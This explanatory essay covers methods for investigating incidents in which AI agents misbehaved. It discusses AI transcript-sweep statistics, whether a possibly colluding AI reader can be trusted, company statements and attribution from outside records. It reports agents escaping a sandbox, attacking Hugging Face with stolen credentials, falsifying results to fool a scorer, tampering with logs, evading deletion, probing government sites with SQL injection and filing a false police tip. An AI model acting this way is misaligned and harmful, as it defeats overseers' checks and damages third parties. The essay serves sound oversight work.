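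Some published counts come from rough searches. The agents had tried to build "tripwires", programs that would send information about the scorer to the board after an agent finished its task. A text search designed with an analysis agent's help found 351 matching messages, but METR expects most were false positives.

### What a clean sweep shows

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a search finds. Suppose that the transcripts contain k cases, and that a sweep finds each one with probability s. The chance of missing any particular case is 1 − s. If the misses are independent, meaning that missing one case makes the sweep no more likely to miss another, the chance of missing all of them is

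P(clean sweep) = (1 − s)^k

The table gives this chance for different values of s. The last column shows the largest number of cases that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a clean result.

| Sensitivity | Chance of missing 1 case | Chance of missing all of 3 | Chance of missing all of 10 | Cases a clean sweep cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 4 |
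| 70% | 30% | 3% | Under 0.001% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% | 1 |

A search that finds no cases of a behaviour is therefore good evidence that the behaviour was not common, but weak evidence that it never happened. METR found no agent that actually alerted a human, but if one had and the search had a sensitivity of 70%, Sol would have missed it 30% of the time. Even a sensitivity of 90% would not be especially reassuring when a single case would matter a great deal.

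The formula also depends heavily on misses being independent, and METR's experience gives reason to doubt that they are. An earlier sweep for deception had flagged none of the falsified results that METR later found. If that sweep covered the 285 transcripts from the second visit, and about 7% of them, or 20, contained a falsified result, then with 50% sensitivity and independent misses, the chance of missing all 20 would have been about one in a million.

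Sol more likely missed them all for the same reason. METR's deception sweep on the second visit looked specifically for attempts to deceive people, but the agents were falsifying results to fool an automated scorer. Sol also had trouble following the background programs that did much of the falsifying. Either problem could cause the sweep to miss a whole class of cases.

To allow for this, let q be the probability that the sweep cannot recognise a certain kind of case at all. The chance of a clean result becomes

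P(clean sweep) = q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)^k

As the number of cases in the transcripts grows, the chance that a model able to recognise the behaviour misses all of them shrinks towards zero. The chance that the model cannot recognise the behaviour at all does not change. If that chance is 10%, the chance that the model finds nothing never falls below 10%, even if the transcripts contain a thousand cases.

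### Correcting a count for missed cases

When a sweep does find cases, an investigator can adjust the total for the ones it probably missed. Let p be the true share of transcripts with the behaviour and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of innocent transcripts that the sweep flags. The flagged share F then combines true cases and false alarms:

F = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives

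p = (F − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

METR found falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so F is about 7.4%. It did not publish a sensitivity for this sweep, so the next table uses assumed values to show how much sensitivity matters.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected share | Transcripts |
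|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 8.2% | 107 |
| 70% | 0% | 10.5% | 137 |
| 50% | 0% | 14.8% | 192 |
| 70% | 2% | 7.9% | 103 |
| 70% | 5% | 3.7% | 48 |

The first three rows are the most relevant because METR counted a transcript only if further analysis found clear evidence of falsification, which should have removed most false alarms. The last row would be a serious possibility if the hits had not been checked. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean that about two thirds of the 96 flagged transcripts contained no falsification.

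METR could have estimated the sweep's sensitivity from cases that it found by other means. If it had found ten falsified transcripts without the sweep, and the sweep had flagged seven of them, 70% would have been a reasonable first estimate. METR mentions several cases that the sweep missed, but doesn't report how many independently discovered cases the sweep caught.

Even a good estimate of this kind would apply only to cases like the ones used to make it, and all the falsified results that METR found were obvious tests. The sweep was presumably less likely to catch a carefully disguised falsification, and investigators cannot use the correction to work out how many of those there were.

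### Checking the AI reader

METR's work offers some evidence on how investigators could make AI readings of transcripts more reliable, though METR did not set out to compare remedies. Investigators could, for example, plant transcripts containing known cases among the real ones and count how many the AI finds. METR tested its estimated timestamps in a similar way, and Anthropic's second search could be checked against the four incidents already known.

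Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of an AI reader's sensitivity. If the reader finds all 10 planted cases, the exact 95% confidence interval still extends down to 69%, compared with 88% if it finds all 30. By the end of its inquiry, METR had 96 known examples of falsified results, which it could have used to test new instructions or another model. They would have made a fairly easy test, however, and realistic examples of subtle deception are much harder to produce.

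Repeating a search can also help. When METR and then OpenAI looked for the writers of the same 15 messages, METR found three and OpenAI found six. The sensitivity of METR's search was therefore no more than about 50%, although six cases are too few to measure it precisely. The two searches used different methods, which may explain much of the improvement.

Asking a different question can reveal more than repeating the same one, because two runs of one model can agree simply by sharing a bias. METR's sweep for deleted messages found a channel that its sweep for communication outside the main board had missed. By contrast, when a second analysis agent reviewed the malicious submission to Hugging Face, it was more lenient than the first.

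This is the main argument for adding a model from a different developer. If two readers each find 70% of cases and their misses are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 91%

METR's second model, Terra, also came from OpenAI, so it probably shared some of Sol's weaknesses, and METR used it for a different task. The investigation therefore provides no direct evidence of how much a model from another company would have helped. Models from different companies may also miss the same things, since they are trained on much of the same text. But their disagreements would at least give human investigators a short list of passages to read first. OpenAI could have avoided sending transcripts to a competitor by letting the team run a model with publicly available weights on OpenAI's machines.

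Human readers could also check a random sample of what the AI left unflagged, without knowing how it had rated each passage. Suppose the sweep for falsified results had a sensitivity of 70% and so missed 41 transcripts among the roughly 1,200 it did not flag. Someone who read 30 of these at random would have about a 35% chance of finding none of the 41. Reading 100 would reduce that chance to 3%, but would take 5,000 hours at 50 hours per transcript.

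Auditors would need to sample shorter passages instead, and a passage may not make sense without the rest of the transcript. METR's researchers often needed a lot of surrounding context to interpret the agents' messages or reasoning. They read some random passages. For the simpler text searches that sorted messages by type, they also checked samples of both included and excluded messages for mistakes. They did not publish error rates from either exercise.

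### If the reader is deceptive

These checks work best against honest mistakes. METR acknowledges that its method was not robust to deliberate deception by the model. Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in unwanted, out-of-scope activity. METR adds that reading about this cooperation might have made Sol more inclined to collude with the agents in the transcripts. METR noticed no specific lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

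Sol's sweeps identified about 700 participants in the attack, including agents running on Sol itself, and many attempts to tamper with transcripts. This is some evidence against wholesale concealment, because a model trying to hide as much as possible to protect the agents would have reported much less. But a model that deceived more carefully could report the obvious cases and omit a few serious ones. If it could tell planted cases from real ones, it could also pass the sensitivity test.

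Some of METR's findings are more vulnerable to this than others. When Sol flagged a passage in which an agent discussed using a stolen credential, a researcher could check it in the transcript. Researchers can't check for omissions this way, so the findings that no agent alerted a human and that agents rarely tried to deceive people depend much more on Sol's honesty than the finding that agents falsified results does. METR notes that the finding about deceiving people matched the impression it got from OpenAI's researchers, but a few hidden cases would be enough to make that finding misleading.

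METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The volume of text supports this, since an inquiry without AI would have had to ignore nearly all of the transcripts. This justifies using an AI reader, but it doesn't show that the only full reading had to come from a model involved in the incident. The access OpenAI offered also limited the time. With a few more weeks, three people still could not have read everything, but they could have tested Sol on planted cases and had an unrelated model repeat the sweeps that found nothing.

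## What staff and company statements can establish

Some facts about an incident do not appear in any record that outsiders receive. For instance, METR's team had to ask OpenAI whether it had ever planned to release the internal model. The company's statement may be the only evidence on such a point. It may well be true, but readers can weigh it only if the investigators say that it came from the company.

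### Seen, tested or stated

METR mostly indicates the source of a claim through its choice of verbs. When its team found something in a transcript, it reports the event directly, often with a quotation. In one case, an agent found email credentials on a hijacked server and asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. METR gives both agents' reasoning, so the reader does not need OpenAI's interpretation.

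METR could check some of OpenAI's statements against other evidence. For example, OpenAI's date for the end of the attack matches Hugging Face's account, and the transcripts show agents discovering that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

METR repeats other statements without having checked them, and marks them with the words "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested". For example, it repeats OpenAI's claim that it never intended to release the internal model, but offers no evidence of its own.

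Claims that METR introduces with "our understanding is" are harder to judge for reliability. METR uses the phrase for the important point that OpenAI never set up the transcript check that so many agents were trying to fool. OpenAI's staff probably told METR this, but METR does not say so.

The joint inspection of the other 18.8 million entries in the message board's storage area is also hard to grade. METR wrote that it and an OpenAI researcher had "confirmed" that these did not look like intentional communication. "Confirmed" is a strong word for a check that must have relied on samples, since nobody can read 18.8 million entries. Still, looking at data beside an employee is much better than accepting a description of it, because METR saw real entries and could form its own opinion.

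| Basis of the claim | Example from METR's report | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in a record | One agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset owner | The record is false or incomplete |
| Checked against other evidence | The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July | The sources share an error |
| Examined with company staff | The 18.8 million other entries were not messages | The sample missed something |
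| Told by staff | Models had improvised message boards since at least May | The staff misremember or generalise too far |
| Stated by the company | OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model | Nobody outside has checked |

The exact wording of an attestation matters. OpenAI told METR that it had "not observed" agents successfully creating Hugging Face accounts. That statement is weaker than saying that no agent created one, and its value depends on how hard OpenAI looked.

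OpenAI uses similar wording about events on 26 May, when agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used the platform to host a program that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI says it has "no evidence" that these events were connected to the July attack, and notes that they happened in an unrelated research workload. That may be right if "connected" means part of the same operation. But OpenAI also writes that it trained the July agents during the period when agents had a message board and unintended internet access, so the earlier events may have influenced the later ones through training.

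A company can also be honestly mistaken about its own systems. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the internal model's family was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found another version of the model still running and shut that down too. OpenAI would probably have mistakenly told an outsider who asked on 25 July that the models were off.

Written questionnaires are particularly prone to this problem. They let an investigator put the same question to several companies and later hold each one to its exact words, but the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues have seen. For example, an internal team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity in May, but a leader responsible for incident response could truthfully have written on 6 July that they knew of no such thing. A good questionnaire therefore asks whom the company consulted and which records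 it searched before it answered.

### What nine researchers could tell METR

The nine researchers METR interviewed in some depth had studied the attack afterwards, while investigating the incident. METR does not report interviewing the staff who answered the alert in June or decided to restart the tests in July, and the terms of its work excluded OpenAI's response. The nine researchers were well placed to explain the data, but they might have had only second-hand knowledge of earlier decisions.

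Staff statements were most useful as leads. Several staff members told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI later reported that agents posted the first message on 12 May and that by 17 June they were also holding two-way exchanges on a second installation of Artifactory. Another researcher had mentioned that OpenAI trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI confirmed that it had trained the internal model partly for this, and believes that the unauthorised message boards grew out of such training. OpenAI thus confirmed both leads, but it is also the company whose staff supplied them.

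Staff also told METR that they were running dedicated monitoring systems to look for severe deception in the transcripts, and had found nothing notable so far. This is much weaker evidence, because the work was unfinished and METR does not report how many transcripts the systems had scanned or how well they could detect deception.

Employees can steer an investigation even when they are trying to help. For its first search for deception, METR used some transcripts that an OpenAI researcher had identified as important and, as a sensible precaution, added others at random. Staff who know the material can save investigators a lot of time, but will naturally direct them to what the company has already found.

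Interviews with other staff would have helped clarify the events of 27 June. OpenAI writes that its responders traced the suspicious activity to an evaluation that was "using Artifactory as an improvised message board". This could mean that the responders recognised the message board that day, or that they traced the activity to the evaluation and OpenAI worked out the rest later. If the first reading is right, somebody at OpenAI understood the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the information never reached the leaders who needed it. An investigator could probably settle the matter in an afternoon by reading the incident ticket and asking each responder separately what they had understood and whom they had told.

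### Two reports on one attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's is 91. But OpenAI's report covers a much longer period.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | 20 April to 29 July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's logs, transcripts and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
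| Number of agents involved | Not given | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack |
| The agents' own words | One short message from May | Thirty excerpts of reasoning and many messages |
| OpenAI's response | A summary | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's training | Several examples and trends | Out of scope |

The two reports complement each other in places. METR knew that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July but was not sure whether they had used them. OpenAI reports that agents forged a credential and, half an hour later, used it to list Artifactory's users, groups, permissions and licences.

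METR had not seen OpenAI's report, so it could not compare the two accounts before publication. The accounts disagree on several points.

Some of the disagreements are easy to explain. OpenAI dates the first message on the July board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR puts it at about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that started the board found it could create directories, made some as tests, and used one to ask for help only about seven hours later. OpenAI's log entry records the creation of a directory, probably one of these tests.

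The reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that most mainly sought information about the scorer. But when METR classified the primary and secondary motives of 100 agents, it found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Most agents apparently sought both, and the reports disagree about which mattered more.

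The conflict over tampering is more serious. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found 96 transcripts containing falsified results. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave METR, but neither report establishes this. METR guessed that any AI scorer OpenAI used would have read transcripts like METR's.

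OpenAI could resolve this by looking up the command from one of METR's 96 cases in the log that its monitors read. If that log also contains the false result, OpenAI's statement is wrong. This matters because OpenAI plans to catch future incidents partly with monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's claims about its safeguards are among its most favourable to itself, and outsiders have had little chance to test them. OpenAI reports that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. It attributes this result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it did. OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before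 the agents breached Hugging Face. These claims may be correct, but OpenAI made them after it knew what the attack looked like, and METR's terms excluded assessing how well the safeguards work.

Outsiders could easily check other company figures with a little more data. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. METR already had the messages, so it could have recalculated the 93% figure if it had a list of the 198 tasks.

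In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that CrowdStrike and other advisers had been helping to validate its understanding of what the models did on its own network and on Hugging Face's. OpenAI's August report describes CrowdStrike's task as validating "key findings". OpenAI does not list those findings, describe the records that CrowdStrike examined or mention any disagreements. CrowdStrike may have had better access to the relevant logs than METR did, but readers have almost no basis for judging its work, whereas METR explained its methods and admitted its mistakes. CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

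OpenAI's report does not mention that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped early on 12 July. METR suspected that an external process had killed them. The omission is puzzling because OpenAI ran the machines and should be able to find out whether that happened.

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its employees. The lack of employee reasoning is more damaging because nobody else has published it, whereas METR published plenty of the models' reasoning. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Readers can't choose between these descriptions without knowing what the staff thought the signals meant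 at the time.

### How outsiders tested Microsoft's explanation

In 2023 Microsoft published an explanation it could not support for a serious security failure, and a panel with no power to compel evidence got the company to correct it. That summer, hackers whom the US government links to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens, which let users into their mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw meant that its business and government email systems accepted it too. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

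On 6 September 2023 Microsoft gave what it called the most probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It said a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the key had accidentally ended up in the crash dump, a copy of the computer's memory saved for engineers to examine. The dump had then been moved to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs that would show the theft.

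The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, was already investigating the case. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation, which it received. It also gathered evidence from victims, security researchers and other cloud companies.

The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the September explanation was inaccurate. Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the explanation until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it intended to. Microsoft still considered it most likely that the key had leaked through an operational error and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. In its report, published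 a few weeks later, the Board criticised the company for the delay and concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The Board never found out how the hackers stole the key, but it did establish that Microsoft lacked the evidence its account needed. That was easier to determine and still very useful. Microsoft's account depended on there being a crash dump with the key inside it, which an investigator can ask to see. OpenAI's statement about tampering depends on a particular log, which an investigator can also ask to see.

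The Board could also threaten to criticize Microsoft in a government report. METR had a weaker form of this leverage, but OpenAI could redact METR's report, while Microsoft had no right to redact the Board's.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. The Board existed under an executive order, and no statute protected it.

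### What employees risk by talking

A visiting investigator will usually meet staff under conditions that discourage them from speaking frankly. The company may choose the witnesses, as OpenAI will for Apollo Research. It can then pick well-informed people who had no part in the decisions being investigated. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking for people by role, such as everyone who was on call on 27 June, and by reporting any refusal.

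If a company escort sits in on an interview, an engineer who contradicts the official account does so in front of their employer. METR does not mention whether anyone else attended its conversations. Lawyers usually advise staff to say only what they know first-hand, because a careless guess could come up in a lawsuit, but an investigator looking for causes often needs the guesses too.

Confidentiality agreements are another difficulty, because employees may not know what they are allowed to disclose. Written permission to share confidential information, which Anthropic gave in its agreement with METR, is more helpful than a general assurance that employees may cooperate. Employees who misjudge what they can say can face severe consequences. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned.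 OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former employees from it, but until then people who had signed had good reason to keep quiet.

The following month, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. The decision to let the June evaluation continue, for example, may have been a serious mistake without breaking any law.

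California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

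A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An employee who was worried about the message board in May would have had to argue that it indicated a danger on that scale, or that OpenAI had broken the act.

These protections also cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the on-call security team might qualify, but an engineer who maintained Artifactory might not. Contractors are not covered. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report violations of the law.

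The act protects employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so an OpenAI researcher who told METR something that managers wanted to keep private would have to rely on the company's permission or on some other law.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in this respect, covering contractors and, under some conditions, people who go public. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extended the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. This could help staff in a developer's European offices, but they would still have to show reasonable grounds to believe the company was breaking the law.

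## Evidence the developer does not hold

An agent that uses the internet leaves records on computers that its developer does not control. Anyone who can read those records can start investigating without the developer's permission, and can examine dates and systems that an agreed scope would exclude. In September 2026, four researchers showed from public web pages that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board. Nearly all of that activity ended by 22 June, four days before the period that OpenAI allowed METR to examine.

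A victim, a cloud provider, a software package registry or a public website may hold records of an incident that the developer does not. Each has records only of the part of the agent's work that reached it.

| Holder | What the record usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Commands, logins, times, network addresses, damage | Who ran the agent, and with what instructions |
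| Hosting service | Programs the agent ran and files it stored there | What the agent did elsewhere |
| Package registry | The uploaded file, the account and the time | Why the agent wrote it |
| Public wiki | The text and time of each edit, sometimes the address | The reasoning behind the edit |
| Web archive | The exact page requested, the time and the reply | Who asked the archive to fetch it |
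| Recipient of an online form | The message and the time | Whether an AI wrote it |

Network addresses are easy to misread. An address identifies the last machine that passed the traffic on, which may be a rented server or a relay. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the company usually knows which customer was using it, but outsiders don't.

### What Hugging Face worked out by itself

Hugging Face published two accounts of the attack before OpenAI released its technical report. The disclosure of 16 July explained that the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The agents then collected credentials and moved between clusters of machines.

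Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of the attack, as METR did later. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR could get a model without such safeguards, but outsiders who cannot do so need a capable open model.

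A much longer technical timeline followed on 27 July. The next day, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a blog post with the same title as the timeline, that OpenAI had not yet explained in detail how its agents had escaped. Outsiders can learn something about an incident even from a supplier's routine documents, and by then JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had published release notes crediting OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in it.

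The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the passage quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs the agents left on a code sandbox, a machine for running programs in isolation. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, so its own servers are very unlikely to have recorded the actions of the first two days.

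Hugging Face was best placed to describe the damage. It reported that its controls had blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents had still opened one file containing 136 keys. It also had to correct what it had written about other organisations. A testing program that played a part in the attack carried the name of a known benchmark, CyberGym. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that an unknown third party had set up the program and given it that label. Anyone can choose such a label, so a name in a log doesn't prove who was responsible. Hugging Face also made clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test.

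### A message board in public view

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched for signs that AI agents were using public websites to communicate, and published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Between May and early July 2026, agents posted about 18,000 times to DSE Wiki, a German-language site for programmers, and related wikis. DSE Wiki had received 20 edits in the previous ten years.

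The agents were working on timed research tasks, each with several rounds of questions. After the first round, an agent might have only about a minute to answer. The agents could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They got around this with GET requests, which browsers ordinarily use to fetch pages. Some old websites also accept changes through GET requests, so a tool meant only for reading can write to them.

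Many agents received the same questions, so one agent's answers could help another. The agents posted answers, tried to predict later questions and shared ways around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent described a trick for getting past the sandbox's network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have made it work. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup whose name started with ZZZ.

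The researchers could reconstruct most of the deleted pages because the wiki keeps a history of edits, but it saves only edits of more than 64 characters, so some shorter ones are gone. The wiki also publicly logs its visitors' addresses, which gave the researchers evidence about OpenAI as well as the agents. The first visits from addresses registered to OpenAI came on 21 June, and their browsing patterns looked human. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the wiki received visits from 33 addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI.

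If the researchers read these visits correctly, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki nearly eleven weeks before the public did. METR's terms in August did not cover whether anyone there knew that early. An address in a log shows only that someone on a network loaded a page, not who they were or what they understood. One version of the researchers' report refers to "OpenAI-related" addresses and another to those of OpenAI employees. The second description is probably right, but the log alone does not establish it.

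Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites within hours. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, told Reuters that he had found 18 and that there was almost certainly more to find, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Searches like these set only a minimum, because they find only agents that wrote in public, on sites that kept the text, in words that somebody thought to search for.

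### Whose agents were they?

An investigator trying to attribute an action to a developer should ask how likely each clue would be if that developer was responsible, and how likely it would be otherwise. A clue is informative only if these two probabilities differ. An investigator would learn almost nothing about who ran a group of agents from the fact that they posted in English, since nearly every developer's agents would do so.

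"Otherwise" can cover several possibilities, including one the researchers took seriously, that an outside customer might have been running OpenAI's models. The table gives rough judgements of how well their main clues fit three explanations.

| Clue | OpenAI ran the agents | A customer ran OpenAI's models | Another developer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half the agents' names refer to OpenAI | Likely | Fairly likely | Possible |
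| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses | Likely | Likely if the customer used Azure | Less likely |
| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually read pages within minutes of an edit | Likely | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
| OpenAI addresses visited the day before the edits stopped | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Agents tried attacks that OpenAI's public safeguards would probably block | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |

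The names alone are weak evidence, because models from other developers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. The Azure addresses and the fetching tool make another developer less likely, but they do little to rule out a customer. Even the staff visits are somewhat consistent with a customer, since OpenAI might have discovered the misuse and closed the account. The best evidence that OpenAI itself was responsible is the scale of the activity and the missing safeguards. collusion.wiki counts over 3,700 agent names in six weeks, which would have been an unusual and expensive project for anyone outside an AI company.

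Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such clues. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each clue multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(clue | developer X) / P(clue | not developer X)

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe OpenAI or any real case. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that developer X ran some agents, which is odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

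| Invented clue | Chance if X | Chance if not X | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' names mention X | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Traffic comes from X's usual cloud company | 90% | 30% | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| X's staff visited the site before anyone had reported it | 50% | 2% | 25 | 112.5 | 99% |

This calculation works only if each probability takes the earlier clues into account. Suppose the agents also sign their messages with X's name and add it to their web requests. An investigator who treated these as two new clues, each with a ratio of 6, would multiply the original odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which gives odds of 54 and a probability of 98% from the names alone. But if one line in the agents' instructions produced all three clues, anyone who has seen the first should expect the other two, whoever wrote that line. The extra ratios are then close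 to 1, and the probability stays at about 60%.

One decision about where to host the agents could explain nearly all of the Azure addresses, so the 17,000 edits to the wiki are not 17,000 separate reasons to suspect OpenAI.

Similar habits can also suggest a connection where there is none. Agents on the wiki put ZZZ at the start of a page name, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face began their messages with "zz". Both groups faced alphabetical lists, so each had a practical reason to choose the last letter. The researchers think the groups were separate. One reason, which Fortune (2026) reports, is that the agents on the wiki had permission to use the web, while the attackers had to escape a sandbox to reach it.

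OpenAI did not at first confirm that the agents were its own. It said it had not been allowed to examine the findings before publication, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. It had issued a fuller response by 5 September, the date of *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* reports that the company acknowledged its agents had written to several websites. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intend, and so as a matter for research papers rather than incident reports. It accepted that this distinction no longer worked and promised a new disclosure policy.

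A company has little reason to falsely admit something like this, so the acknowledgement is strong evidence that the researchers had identified the right developer. They still could not tell from public pages whether the tasks were part of training or a test. They also lacked the chains of thought, which would have shown much more about the agents' motives.

### Requests preserved in a Portuguese archive

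By November, when OpenAI announced it as one of four assessors, Transluce had already investigated agents without any access to the company that ran them. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used data from Arquivo.pt, a public web archive in Portugal. The archive fetches and saves a page for anyone who asks, and agents had been using it to reach other websites.

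On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests through it to a US Department of Education site with statistics on civil rights in schools. One was a crude attempt at SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary request. Where the site expected a state's number, the agent sent "1 OR 1=1". Since 1 always equals 1, a badly built database might have returned the records of every state. In the previous 40 seconds, the archive had captured requests with other odd values, such as −1 and 999. The researchers did not have the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell whether these requests were preparations for the attack or clumsy attempts to learn how the site numbered its states.

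The researchers found that the year, states and type of bullying in the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google that tests how well models find obscure facts. The wider activity was therefore probably a research task, and the agents had probably not been told to hack anything. The match is much weaker evidence of who ran the agents, because any developer can use a public benchmark.

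The main clue to their identity is a tag beginning with "oai", which appears in more than 10,000 of the requests. In the example from Cable and colleagues, a string of digits follows. If the first ten digits count seconds since the start of 1970, as computer timestamps usually do, they represent 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June, 17 seconds before the archive recorded the request. The tag therefore probably came from a program that added the current time to each address, perhaps to make the archive fetch a fresh copy. If one agent wrote that program and others reused it, the 10,000 tags should be counted as a single clue.

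Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that by late September OpenAI had confirmed incidents involving data from the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but was still investigating this one. Transluce was more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attacks. The agents had used the same archive and similar tactics at around the same time, but the researchers declined to attribute the requests to OpenAI with confidence. Their caution was sensible because anyone's agents can use a free public archive.

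Cable and colleagues link to the archive's copies of individual requests, so readers can check the requests with an institution that neither Transluce nor OpenAI controls.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, someone submitted a tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. The sender claimed to remember a person "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. The name and contact fields were blank, according to the news site The Insider. The form flagged the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

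The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Anthropic told the police this on 7 October, and the police published a statement before the company released its own report. According to that report, the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

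The police statement agrees with Anthropic's but is partly based on it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* attributes the time of the tip, the date of its discovery and the description of the test to information that Anthropic gave the police. The police could independently confirm that the tip existed and add what happened to it after it arrived, which Anthropic could not see. Everything else in their statement came from Anthropic, so it should not be treated as independent evidence of what the model was doing or why.

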